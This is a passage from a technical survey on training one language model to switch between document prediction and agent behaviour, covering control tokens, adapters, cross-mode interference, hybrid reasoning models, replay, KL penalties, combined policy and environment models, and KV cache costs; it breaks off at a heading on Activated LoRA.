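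ToCoRL finished within half a point of ordinary reinforcement learning on both AIME tests, which shows that the new way of answering factual questions did little harm to the model's mathematics. But the model practised mathematics throughout, so even this result does not test whether an ability survives without training.

In a second experiment, imitation training on long reasoning raised the base model's AIME 2024 score from 15.1 to 56.5 per cent but lowered its SimpleQA score from 24.2 to 19.6 per cent. ToCoRL then raised the SimpleQA score to 28.1 per cent. Some of the facts that seemed lost were probably still in the weights, but unused because of the way the model answered. Document probabilities might be recoverable in the same way, but accuracy on factual questions cannot show this.

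A model trained with ToCoRL switches between reasoning styles according to the question. It needs no prefix, so the user no longer chooses the style. A model that switches between prediction and agent behaviour would need to leave that choice to the user, because the same unfinished document might call for a continuation in one mode and a helpful reply in the other.

### Costs compared with an adapter

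Control tokens need almost no extra memory. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, two new tokens add 16,384 numbers across the input and output layers, or about 33 KB at two bytes each. The rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B described earlier takes about 88 MB. Control tokens also make it easy to serve many users at once, because requests in both modes pass through the same weights and a server can process them in one batch. With an unmerged adapter, the software has to apply the correction to some requests in the batch and skip it for others.

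Training takes more compute, because the model must keep training on documents to maintain prediction mode. If documents made up half the training tokens, the model would process twice as many tokens for the same amount of agent training. Updating all the weights also requires a separate reference model for the KL penalty.

Control tokens also don't guarantee, as an adapter does, that prediction mode matches the base model, so developers have to measure how much the modes interfere. They need to test perplexity across many kinds of documents after each round of agent training. Most of the evidence on interference comes from hybrid reasoning models, which switch between long reasoning and direct answers.

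## How training in one mode changes the other

Both modes use the same weights, so training in one mode can change the other, even with a control token to separate them. Suppose a model scores how likely an answer is to follow a question by adding two numbers. The first, a, is the same in both modes. The second is b after the act token and c after the predict token. A training step on agent data raises a and b by 0.1 each. The total rises by 0.2 in agent mode, as intended, but it also rises by 0.1 in prediction mode, although the step used no documents. Training on documents can correct this by lowering c, so one model can in principle hold both behaviours. Without that training, the error remains, and later steps on agent data can add to it.

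### The interference formula

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WeAct*, a method that gives a web-research agent several adapters, express this effect as a formula. Let ω be the shared weights, Lⱼ and Lₖ the losses in modes j and k, and gⱼ and gₖ the gradients of those losses. A training step of size η on mode k moves the weights to ω − ηgₖ, and the loss of mode j changes by

Lⱼ(ω − ηgₖ) − Lⱼ(ω) = −η gⱼ·gₖ + O(η²)

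The inner product gⱼ·gₖ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is negative if the two modes mostly move the weights in opposite directions. With η = 0.01, an inner product of −2 changes the loss of mode j by −0.01 × (−2) = 0.02, while an inner product of +2 would lower it by 0.02. Agent training can therefore improve prediction when the inner product is positive, perhaps because both modes need the same knowledge of a programming language.

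The term O(η²) covers effects that shrink with the square of the step size, and it matters when the switch starts from a good predictor. If pretraining has brought the document loss close to a minimum, the gradient gⱼ is close to zero and the first term almost vanishes. But moving away from a minimum raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the distance, so weights that move ten times as far in the same direction raise it about a hundred times as much. A few reward updates may therefore look harmless even though a long run does harm.

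With an adapter on a frozen base, agent training changes only the adapter's parameters. The gradient of the prediction loss with respect to those parameters is zero, so the inner product and the later terms are zero too. The same holds for two adapters on one frozen base. In WeAct's tests, by contrast, a single adapter trained on one skill after another lost part of its earlier gains.

### Hybrid reasoning models

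Hybrid reasoning models are the best-studied case of control tokens at scale. In thinking mode they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and in non-thinking mode they answer directly. Both are forms of agent mode rather than text prediction, because the model responds to a user's request in each. These models still show how well one set of weights can keep two trained behaviours separate.

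Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, is a well-documented example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest models. In the first two, the models learned to reason by imitating long worked solutions and then through reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The last two added non-thinking mode. In the third stage, which the team calls thinking mode fusion, the models trained on both thinking and non-thinking examples. A flag in the user's message marked the mode, and non-thinking responses began with an empty reasoning block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models acquired both modes by learning from the larger ones.

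The Qwen team gave up this design three months later. It released a separate non-thinking model on 21 July 2025 and its thinking counterpart on 25 July (Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*). The team said on X that it would train the two separately "so we can get the best quality possible", as quoted by VentureBeat. By the end of the month, it had also split the 30-billion-parameter model, a change that Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, describes as a reversal of the April design.

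The new non-thinking model scored 51.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 32.9 for its predecessor. This is weak evidence that sharing weights had held the old model back, because the newer release may have differed in other ways. One likely difference is how much it reasons in its visible answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter model from the same series of separate releases, which has no thinking mode. It wrote an average of 9,932 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and got 63 per cent right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that answers directly, wrote 1,729 tokens and got 7 per cent right.

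Other developers kept one hybrid model. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, a month after Qwen's split, and *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among hybrid models along with Google's Gemini. The Qwen team later returned to the hybrid design. Its *Qwen3.5 2B* model card on Hugging Face lists separate scores for non-thinking mode, and according to DeepInfra's copy of the card, Qwen3.5 models support both modes. The team's reasons for returning are unclear.

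The modes still perform differently. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (October 2026) tested several Qwen3.5 models with and without thinking. Thinking raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 53.4 to 67.0 but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 58.6 to 54.0.

### Controlled tests of leakage

For *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the same Qwen2.5 7B model on 80,000 examples each, because comparing a released hybrid with an unrelated instruct model would not show much about what caused any difference. One training set had only thinking answers, one had only direct answers, and the third mixed them in a ratio of five to four. To measure leakage, they counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which usually signal that a model is reconsidering its work. The table gives results on MATH500, a set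 of 500 mathematics problems, with these words counted over all responses.

| Training data | Mode tested | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | Thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Direct only | Non-thinking | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Both | Thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Both | Non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

Thinking mode hardly changed, but reasoning leaked into non-thinking answers, which became about seven times longer and full of reflection words. They also became more accurate, because the model was reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. The amount of leakage depended heavily on the test, however. On AIME 2024, the mixed model's non-thinking answers contained only one reflection word in total.

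Some of the leakage may be due to less training on direct answers rather than to the mixture itself. All three datasets were the same size, so the mixed model was trained on about 36,000 direct answers, while the direct-only model was trained on 80,000.

Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained on far more data, leaked much less. On MATH500 it produced 646 reflection words in non-thinking mode and 83,703 in thinking mode. Wang and colleagues also report that a language-model judge found reasoning in 92 to 100 per cent of non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models. *Path-Lock Expert* gives the same results but describes them as covering only answers that the word count had already flagged. In the example both papers print, the user's prompt asks the model to reason step by step, so some of the visible working may come from following that instruction rather than from leakage.

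Several changes to training shortened the non-thinking answers. Increasing the data from 20,000 to 140,000 examples brought the average on MATH500 down to 776 tokens, close to the original instruct model's 609. Using a larger share of direct answers and different questions for the two modes also shortened them. With 20,000 examples, training on thinking data first and then on both thinking and non-thinking data gave non-thinking answers of 870 tokens, compared with 2,214 when the two were mixed from the start.

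Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking examples produce large gradients that overwhelm those from direct examples, and that if the model learns to reason first, in the second phase it only has to learn when to reason. They have not tested this explanation separately. If it is right, a developer training predict and act tokens should finish with a phase that covers both modes rather than a long run of agent training alone.

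Their final recipe combined two-phase training with the larger dataset, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In non-thinking mode it had these effects compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples:

| Test | Recipe | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mixed | 63.2% | 1,086 | 5,917 |
| MATH500 | New | 63.6% | 586 | 522 |
| MMLU-STEM | Mixed | 81.0% | 2,014 | 24,653 |
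| MMLU-STEM | New | 60.6% | 957 | 4,017 |

The recipe maintained accuracy in both modes on MATH500, but accuracy on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, fell by 20 points, probably because the leaked reasoning had been producing many of the right answers. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the recipe maintains accuracy in both modes, without limiting the claim to MATH500.

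Leakage can therefore improve a reasoning model's score, but it has no comparable benefit for a text predictor, because raising the probability of helpful answers lowers the probability of real continuations.

### Giving each mode its own layers

The interference formula adds up a contribution from every shared weight, so sharing fewer weights should reduce leakage. *Path-Lock Expert*, by many of the same researchers, tests this on the thinking switch. The model has two copies of each feed-forward layer, one for each mode, and the control token selects which copy to use for the whole response. Attention layers, embeddings and the output layer remain shared. The extra copies increase the parameter count to about 1.67 times the original, but each response uses no more computation than before.

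The researchers used this design to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 27,000 thinking and 27,000 direct answers, then compared it with the two-phase recipe from 2025. On AIME 2024, its non-thinking answers averaged 0.35 reflection words, compared with 6.01 for the two-phase recipe, and used half as many tokens. Accuracy in non-thinking mode was 44.7 per cent, compared with 35.3 per cent for the two-phase recipe. Accuracy in thinking mode was about 60 per cent for both.

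The results are less clear on other tests and models. Accuracy on MATH500 was about one point lower than with the older recipe. A version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote no reflection words on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but its answers were a third longer than the baseline's. The paper reports that both designs trained on identical data, yet several of the Qwen2.5 baseline's scores match those published in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, which used a different dataset. The Qwen3 comparison is therefore safer to rely on.

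Some leakage remained even with separate feed-forward layers, and there was more of it when the starting model already reasoned at length. The researchers suspect that it comes through the shared attention layers. These layers would also be the main concern when switching between prediction and agent behaviour, because agent training changes them and the design has no way to restore the base model's values. Freezing them and one copy of the feed-forward layers would make the other copy a very large adapter.

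### Replaying documents

Replay means continuing to train a model on old material while it learns something new. OpenAI used replay for InstructGPT in 2022, when it added the ordinary pretraining loss to reinforcement learning to limit the drop in performance on standard language benchmarks. OpenAI did not use separate tokens for prediction and assistant behaviour.

The interference formula shows how replay works and why it has a cost. If a step follows the agent gradient gₖ plus λ times the document gradient gⱼ, the document loss changes by

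−η(gⱼ·gₖ + λ|gⱼ|²)

ignoring the smaller terms. Take η = 0.01 and an inner product of −2 as before, and let both squared lengths, |gⱼ|² and |gₖ|², be 4. Without replay, the agent's loss falls by 0.04 and the document loss rises by 0.02. With λ = 0.5, the document loss does not change, but the agent's loss falls by only 0.03.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested replay using text generated by a frozen copy of the model from before the new training, rather than stored documents. In their most relevant experiment, a 205-million-parameter model trained first on 30 billion tokens of web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning made it noticeably worse at predicting the original kind of text. Replay greatly reduced the damage, and generated text worked as well as real text. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and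 forgot more, but this was measured with the adapter on.

This experiment measured document prediction directly, which most studies of forgetting do not. But the new task was also text prediction, so the experiment does not test what happens when reinforcement learning changes the shared weights.

The model's spare capacity also matters. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their English predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Llama 3 8B was pretrained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 70B on about 210. If the result holds for models this large, keeping both modes will be harder in smaller models that have trained for longer, however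 good the replay data is.

Other evidence on replay is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a model kept much of its earlier factual knowledge when only 10 per cent of the new training data was replay.
- *CapTrack* (2026) removed general replay data from training on legal tasks. The effect on forgetting varied with the model, the ability and the training method, and replay sometimes made it worse.
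- *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) used 59 of 256 training examples for replay. With examples that the model generated for a bank of tasks, it lost 3.5 per cent of its initially correct answers on held-out tasks, compared with 5.0 per cent for random replay. The gain on the new task was half as large, at 0.49 points instead of 0.98.

Developers already use replay to preserve a mode. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included some of the model's original post-training data and its own reasoning-mode outputs. These studies and the Jupiter-N recipe concern facts, skills or reasoning, and none measures perplexity in a separate prediction mode.

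### A KL penalty in prediction mode

Replay can use the ordinary next-token loss or, as the previous section suggested, penalise changes in the model's probabilities under the predict token. The second option gives the loss

L = −J(act) + λ · E[ KL( π₀(· | x), π(· | predict, x) ) ]

Here π₀ is the frozen base model, π is the model in training, E is the average over positions in ordinary documents, and x is the text up to each position. J(act) is the agent's objective, as before.

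The two options are closely related, because reducing the divergence is the same as reducing the next-token loss on text that the base model wrote. The divergence is the average of log π₀ − log π over tokens drawn from the base model, and training cannot change log π₀. The penalty gives a less noisy signal, because it uses the whole distribution instead of a single token.

Marek and colleagues found that the KL penalty caused less forgetting than the next-token loss, though the gap was small in the 205-million-parameter model. It was much larger when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. A KL penalty nearly eliminated it, whether they applied it to text the model had generated or to pretraining documents from OLMo 3. Using the next-token loss on the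 OLMo documents caused more forgetting than no replay. One explanation they offer is that the next-token loss forced the model to learn a new distribution, while the penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

Given only the marker that opens a document, the instruct model generated replay text that looked like pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial and the beginning of a Python program. But a penalty that keeps the trained model close to an instruct model also preserves any damage from post-training, so switching between prediction and agent behaviour requires the base model as the reference.

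The experiments with small models come close to testing a predict token. Every generated sequence began with an identifier for its corpus. Without it, the model would have had no indication of which kind of text to predict, and its measured loss would have risen even without any forgetting. The penalty therefore protected predictions made after a particular token. However, both corpora were ordinary text, and the experiments used no rewards.

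By default, Marek and colleagues used replay batches a quarter the size of the batches of new data, so replay increased the number of training tokens by 25 per cent. But replay let them use a higher learning rate without much forgetting, which shortened training.

If the base model's probabilities were exactly right, a remaining divergence of 0.02 nats per token would raise perplexity by about 2 per cent. The penalty limits the divergence only for the kinds of documents it covers, so predictions for other kinds can still drift.

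## One model as both policy and model of its environment

Researchers have tried several ways of making one language model both an agent's policy and its model of the environment. Their work provides little evidence about text predictors, because none of the studies below tested whether the model could still predict ordinary documents.

### Three arrangements

Li and colleagues, in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguish three ways to combine a policy with an environment model:

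- One language model plays both roles, and prompts tell it which role to play.
- The roles share a model, but each has its own adapter or prompt.
- The agent consults a separate model whose only job is to predict transitions.

RAP, a 2023 system, uses prompts alone to have the same language model propose steps and predict their results during a tree search. According to the survey, this let a 33-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning on a block-stacking puzzle. By contrast, AdvSim2Real's web agent learned from pages that a separate model generated.

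When the policy and the environment model share all their weights, they describe states in the same way and developers have only one model to run. But errors in the environment model feed directly into the policy's training, and the two objectives compete for capacity, often without anyone noticing. Separate models avoid both problems, and one environment model can serve many agents. However, separate models may start to describe states differently. If the environment model starts to summarise pages that it used to give the agent in full, the agent may get worse without any visible error.

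A shared model has to balance two losses if prompts distinguish its roles, but not if each role has its own adapter on a frozen model, because the adapters do not interfere with each other. The survey presents both designs as a compromise with this balancing as the drawback, but the main drawback of separate adapters is that neither role benefits from training for the other.

The survey names no system that uses this compromise, but *EnvACE* (2026) comes close. Its single policy alternates between acting and "world rehearsal", in which it writes the environment's response to its own action. It beat strong baselines on four agent benchmarks, and learning both roles together helped across model sizes. But training rewards both roles only for completing the task, so an inaccurate rehearsal that leads to the right action gets the same reward as an accurate one.

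*SPADE* (2026) uses a system prompt as a mode variable to select its agent role. But its environments are executable, so code presumably computes the next state rather than the language model. Nobody seems to have tried the cleanest switch, which is a separate adapter for each role on one frozen model.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model in both roles, one after the other, and examined how each stage changed the weights. Their main experiments used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained.

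For the first stage, they let this model attempt each training task three times and split the attempts into single transitions, each consisting of recent observations, an action and the observation that followed. They discarded invalid actions and most of the easy cases, which left about 16,000 transitions. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning to predict the next observation. A separate embedding model turned each prediction and the real observation into vectors, and the reward was 1 if the vectors' similarity exceeded 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

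In one example, the agent is at a shelf and considers going to a desk. The real result lists a credit card and a keychain on the desk, but nothing in the last two observations reveals this. A model could therefore rarely earn a reward that required the exact wording, but a plausible description still earns credit under the similarity score.

The second stage trained the policy with a reward for completing tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent on tasks like those in training, on less familiar tasks, and on average.

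| Training | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| Next-state prediction | 33.6 | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| Policy | 84.6 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| Next-state prediction, then policy | 87.0 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

Learning to predict nearly doubled the success rate before the model had received any reward for acting. The full sequence beat policy training alone by 6 points, and most of that gain came from unfamiliar tasks.

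The gain depended heavily on how the first stage worked. Changing the similarity threshold lowered the final average to 71.9 per cent at 0.5 and 76.1 per cent at 0.9, both worse than policy training alone. Expert demonstrations and multi-step predictions also gave worse results than policy training alone, and using a language model as the judge gave about the same result, 78.7 per cent. When the first stage used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, the final average was 60.8 per cent. The sequence also had about eight more hours of training on two processors than policy training alone, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

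Xu and colleagues used 512 held-out transitions to test whether the model could still predict states after policy training. Policy training alone made next-state prediction worse than in the original model. The model trained in sequence kept most of the improvement from its first stage.

These results appear only in a chart, and the measure is ambiguous. The paper describes it as the entropy of the model's distribution over the true next-state tokens and treats lower values as better calibration. This could mean the loss on the true tokens, which measures accuracy, or ordinary entropy, which measures only confidence. A model that gave a wrong token a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01 would have an entropy of 0.06 nats but a loss of 4.6. The result is still encouraging, but it needs repeating with an unambiguous measure.

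### Shared inputs and separate outputs

Xu and colleagues subtracted the weights before each stage from the weights after it, which gave an environment update and a policy update. They then split each matrix into rank-1 pieces by singular value decomposition. For an input x, the update Δ adds

Δx = σ₁u₁(v₁·x) + σ₂u₂(v₂·x) + …

The product v·x measures how strongly the input contains a particular feature. The piece then outputs the direction u multiplied by this product and by σ.

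Suppose an environment update and a policy update each have one piece, with σ = 1 and input direction v = (1, 0). The environment update writes along (1, 0) and the policy update along (0, 1). For the input (3, 5), the environment update adds (3, 0) and the policy update adds (0, 3). Both respond to the same feature, but neither changes what the other writes. Later layers can still mix the two outputs, so the behaviours may not stay independent.

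To test whether real updates behave like this, Xu and colleagues took the 500 leading directions of the environment update in each matrix. They left the environment update in place and either kept or removed the part of the policy update along those directions. The table gives average success rates in per cent; the unaltered model's rate is 84.4.

| Part of the policy update kept | Output directions | Input directions |
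|---|---|---|
| Only the part along the environment update's directions | 58.6 | 81.6 |
| Everything except that part | 88.3 | 83.6 |
| Only the part along 500 random directions | 49.9 | 41.1 |

The policy update worked well without the environment update's output directions and fairly poorly when restricted to them. It remained nearly as effective when restricted to the environment update's input directions. The two updates therefore use similar input features but have mostly different output directions.

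The shared inputs are the more surprising result, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Removing the shared inputs also did little harm, so the policy update must have had other inputs it could use.

Xu and colleagues argue that the policy gained these alternatives from the sequence. When they trained a policy directly from the original model and removed the same input directions, its success rate fell from 78.3 to 66.0 per cent. This comparison may not be sound. According to the paper's tables, the test adds what remains of the policy update to the original model. But when the researchers kept only one random input direction, which should preserve almost nothing of the update, the model scored 30.2 per cent, far above the original model's 17.7 and close to the environment model's 32.7. The test may therefore have included the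 environment update too, in which case 78.3 is the wrong baseline.

The paper also measures the overlap between two policy updates, one trained from the original model and the other after next-state training. On a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), the average overlap is 0.04 between output directions and 0.63 between input directions. These figures cover only the leading direction in each matrix. With 250 directions, the overlaps are 0.24 and 0.39, a much smaller contrast, although overlap rises somewhat by chance as the number of directions grows. None of these figures compares the environment update with the policy update, so the evidence about that relationship comes from the tests that kept or removed directions.

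### How small the updates can be

Xu and colleagues also reduced each update to its largest pieces, keeping the other intact, and measured task success again. Each column of the table shows the results of reducing one update.

| Rank kept | Environment update reduced | Policy update reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 45.0% |
| 25 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 50 | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| 500 | 84.6% | 85.3% |

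Reducing the environment update to rank 1 lowered performance by about 6 points, while doing the same to the policy update lowered it by nearly 40. The paper concludes that most of the environment update's value to the agent lies in a few directions.

The test measured only task success, so it does not show that a rank-1 update can predict states. The experiment also lacks a version with no environment update, so it is unclear how much the remaining rank-1 piece contributed and how much the policy update could do alone. The paper reports effective rank as well, which estimates how many directions an update spreads across. In every layer, the environment update had a higher effective rank than the policy update trained from the original model. An agent may need only a small part of what the model learned about its environment.

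The results at rank 50 are more useful for building a switch. The agent still succeeded on 83.7 per cent of tasks when both updates were reduced to that rank. Common adapters have similar ranks, so two adapters might be able to hold both roles. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's finding that reinforcement learning needs little adapter capacity. However, Xu and colleagues trained all the weights and reduced the updates afterwards. Training under a rank limit could find a different solution, and they leave adapters to future work.

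They repeated part of the analysis with Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools and talks to a simulated customer. The two policy updates again overlapped little in their outputs (0.04) and heavily in their inputs (0.81). The effect on behaviour was weaker. Confining the policy trained from the original model to the environment update's 250 leading input directions kept 47 per cent of the full sequence's gain over the original model, compared with 72 per cent in ALFWorld. Both benchmarks are text-only, so the results may not carry over to agents that work from screenshots.

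### Merging the two roles

If the updates write in different directions, it should be possible to train them separately and add them together. Xu and colleagues tried this with TIES, which keeps the largest 40 per cent of the entries in each update. It then keeps the larger change where the two updates would move a weight in opposite directions, and averages the changes where they agree. A refinement, KnOTS, first rewrites both updates in a shared set of directions. The standard version shares output directions, and Xu and colleagues added one that shares input directions. The table gives average success in ALFWorld in per cent.

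| Method | Environment model with separately trained policy | Environment model with sequentially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before merging | 78.3 | 84.4 |
| TIES | 78.8 | 84.8 |
| KnOTS, shared outputs | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| KnOTS, shared inputs | 83.2 | 85.9 |

Merging the separately trained models with shared inputs scored within about a point of the full sequence, which supports the idea that the two updates can be learned independently. In the right-hand column, the policy already contained the environment update, so merging effectively strengthened that update.

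τ²-Bench gave a much less favourable result. The best merge of separately trained models succeeded on 40.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 39.3 for the policy alone and 45.0 for the sequence. Merging the environment model with the sequential model lowered its success rate from 45.0 to 39.3 per cent at best.

Another experiment added a next-state prediction loss during the second stage. At every step, the model trained on 32 transitions from its own attempts as well as on the task reward. In ALFWorld, this raised success on familiar tasks from 87.0 to 90.4 per cent but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 81.8 to 79.5.

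Xu and colleagues present merging and the added loss as ways to preserve the environment model, but they report only task success for both methods. A merged agent could succeed more often but predict states less accurately. Merging also produces one fixed set of weights, so the user cannot turn either role off.

### Training both roles without a switch

An agent's transcript already contains the data for both roles, because every action is followed by the environment's response. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, used this to train agents that work in a computer terminal. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model only on the commands it wrote. ECHO adds a prediction loss on the terminal's output:

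L = L_action + λ · L_environment

The model already computes probabilities for every token in the transcript, so the extra loss needs no further attempts and no second pass through the model. Even failed attempts are useful, because they show how the terminal responds.

On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, Qwen3-14B had a success rate of 5.17 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 10.79 per cent with ECHO. For Qwen3-8B, ECHO raised the rate from 2.70 to 5.17 per cent. A version of the 8B model that had first been trained to imitate expert demonstrations hardly improved, from 7.64 to 7.87 per cent.

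Shrivastava and colleagues also measured prediction directly, on transcripts from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. These transcripts are a good test of an environment model because they contain actions that the tested model did not choose. On tasks similar to the training tasks, ECHO lowered Qwen3-8B's loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07. On two less familiar sets, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. The agent therefore improved at both roles without an adapter or added mode token.

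Values of the weight λ from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into actions with predictable but useless results. The collapse presumably came from the prediction loss's effect on the parameters that both roles share, because that loss does not itself reward actions for having predictable results.

Those shared weights can also help the agent. Starting from a trained 8B agent, Shrivastava and colleagues removed the task reward and trained on prediction alone for up to 100 steps. Success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on another unfamiliar set, but fell by 3.9 on a third. These figures use the best scores reached during training, so they probably overstate the benefit. Learning to predict still changed how the model acted, a form of leakage that can be useful.

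Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained the two roles in sequence to avoid conflict between them. In their method, SPA, a model plays a game and writes down the current state, the state it expects next and its action. The researchers replace its descriptions of both states with the true states and train it to imitate the corrected record. They then use reinforcement learning to train it to succeed at the task.

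SPA raised the success rate of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters from 22.1 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning to 70.9 per cent in FrozenLake, a grid game, and from 25.6 to 59.8 per cent in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Much of the Sokoban gain came from giving the model the coordinates of the objects, which raised success to 52.7 per cent without any training on transitions.

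Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding correct predictions during reinforcement learning, as an earlier method does. The resulting model scored 44.5 per cent in Sokoban and 37.7 per cent in FrozenLake. They tentatively suggest that the extra reward interferes with the task reward. ECHO shows that combining the objectives need not cause harm, at least when the prediction term is an ordinary loss with a small weight. Chen and colleagues also used their own version of the earlier method and report single training runs, so their comparison is weak evidence that the two roles should be trained separately.

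According to the SPA paper, SPA does not produce a standalone simulator. The model predicts the next state in the same reasoning that leads to its action, so the prediction depends on the model's plan. What the model learned also did not transfer between games. A model trained on Sokoban did no better in FrozenLake than the original model.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) likewise uses next-state prediction to prepare the model for acting, without building a separate simulator. The agent tries alternative actions at points along expert demonstrations and learns to predict the results, then trains on the demonstrations. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reproduced the prediction stage without experts by using transitions from the model's own best attempts. After the prediction stage, nothing in the method specifically preserves the model's ability to predict its environment.

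These studies disagree about whether policy training damages next-state prediction. Xu and colleagues found that it did, while Shrivastava and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed next-state prediction. In SPA, prediction accuracy rose from 31.9 to 46.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, although the agent was by then visiting different states, which may have been easier to predict. SPA's model also continued to practise prediction, because it wrote predictions as part of its reasoning.

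### When a switch is still needed

A policy and an environment model are easier to combine than an agent and a text predictor, because they produce different parts of a transcript. If a is an action, o the observation that follows and h everything before the action, the probability of a transcript is

π(a₁ | h₁) · M(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · M(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

Here π is the policy and M is the environment model. Making a successful action more likely doesn't require any change to M. By contrast, an agent and a text predictor may need to give different probabilities to the same next token after the same text.

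The markers between turns therefore already work as a mode variable. To predict what a command would do, software can add the command to the transcript, followed by the marker that opens the terminal's reply, and let the model write the output. The software can then delete these additions and try another command. A model trained with ECHO should be able to make these predictions without a separate switch, though it may still treat its chosen action as evidence about facts it cannot see.

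The markers are not enough when the model has to predict actions as well as their results. Suppose a company wants to forecast what a typical employee would type next in a terminal. The employee's command goes in the same place as the agent's, but the agent should give the best command a high probability, while the forecast should include common mistakes. The model therefore needs an additional signal, such as a control token or an adapter, to switch between the two.

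A switch is also useful when the environment model has to remain stable. If several agents rely on it, or developers use it to check an agent's plans, training one policy further should not change the environment model's predictions. Joint training cannot guarantee this, even if the average loss stays low.

Two independent adapters would provide that guarantee, but the agent would lose the benefit of learning to predict. Stacking the adapters could avoid this. Let E be the environment adapter and P the policy adapter. Developers would train E first, freeze it, and then train P on top:

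- prediction mode: W + E
- agent mode: W + E + P

Turning off P would restore the environment model exactly, while the agent could still use what E had learned. This follows the same order as Xu and colleagues but uses adapters instead of full-weight updates. If W were a base model, turning off both adapters would also restore the original text predictor.

A fair comparison with ECHO would use the same starting model and the same amount of computation. Joint training may produce a better agent, because its environment model keeps learning from the new states the agent reaches. A frozen E would gradually become out of date for those states, and updating it would require checking that P still worked.

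## Switching in the middle of a task

An agent that checks a forecast before acting has to switch into prediction mode and back mid-task. By then, its context may hold tens of thousands of tokens of instructions, web pages and tool output. An adapter can take effect almost immediately if it is already in GPU memory. Handling the context takes more computation, because the model processed it with one set of weights and now has to use it with another.

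### Why a change of weights spoils the cache

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's activations. To predict the next token, the model compares the latest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to weight their values. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so software computes each key and value once and stores them in the KV cache.

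The key for token i is xᵢW, where xᵢ is the token's activations and W is the frozen matrix that produces the keys. An adapter that adds a correction Δ to W changes the key to xᵢ(W + Δ). For example, if these were single numbers, with xᵢ = 2, W = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the key would be 1.0 with the adapter off and 1.2 with it on. An adapter on the feed-forward layers also changes keys and values, even if it leaves the attention matrices unchanged, because it changes the activations that reach the next attention layer and every layer above.

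An ordinary LoRA adapter and the frozen model can't use each other's caches. If software reused the wrong cache anyway, the output would come from a mixture of the two models. In prediction mode, the output would then no longer be guaranteed to match the frozen model's exactly.

Software can keep a separate cache for each mode, but this uses a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 KB at two bytes each, so 50,000 tokens take 6.6 GB. A second cache that size is about 75 times as large as the model's rank-16 adapter.

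Replacing a control token at the start of the context also invalidates the cache, even though the weights stay the same. Every later token can attend to the control token, so changing it from predict to act changes the keys and values of everything that follows. Putting the new token at the point of the switch keeps the earlier cache valid, but the model has then processed the earlier text in the old mode and needs training on texts that change mode partway through. Korbak and colleagues trained their models on such texts, with labels that could change from one sentence to the next.

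### Activated LoRA

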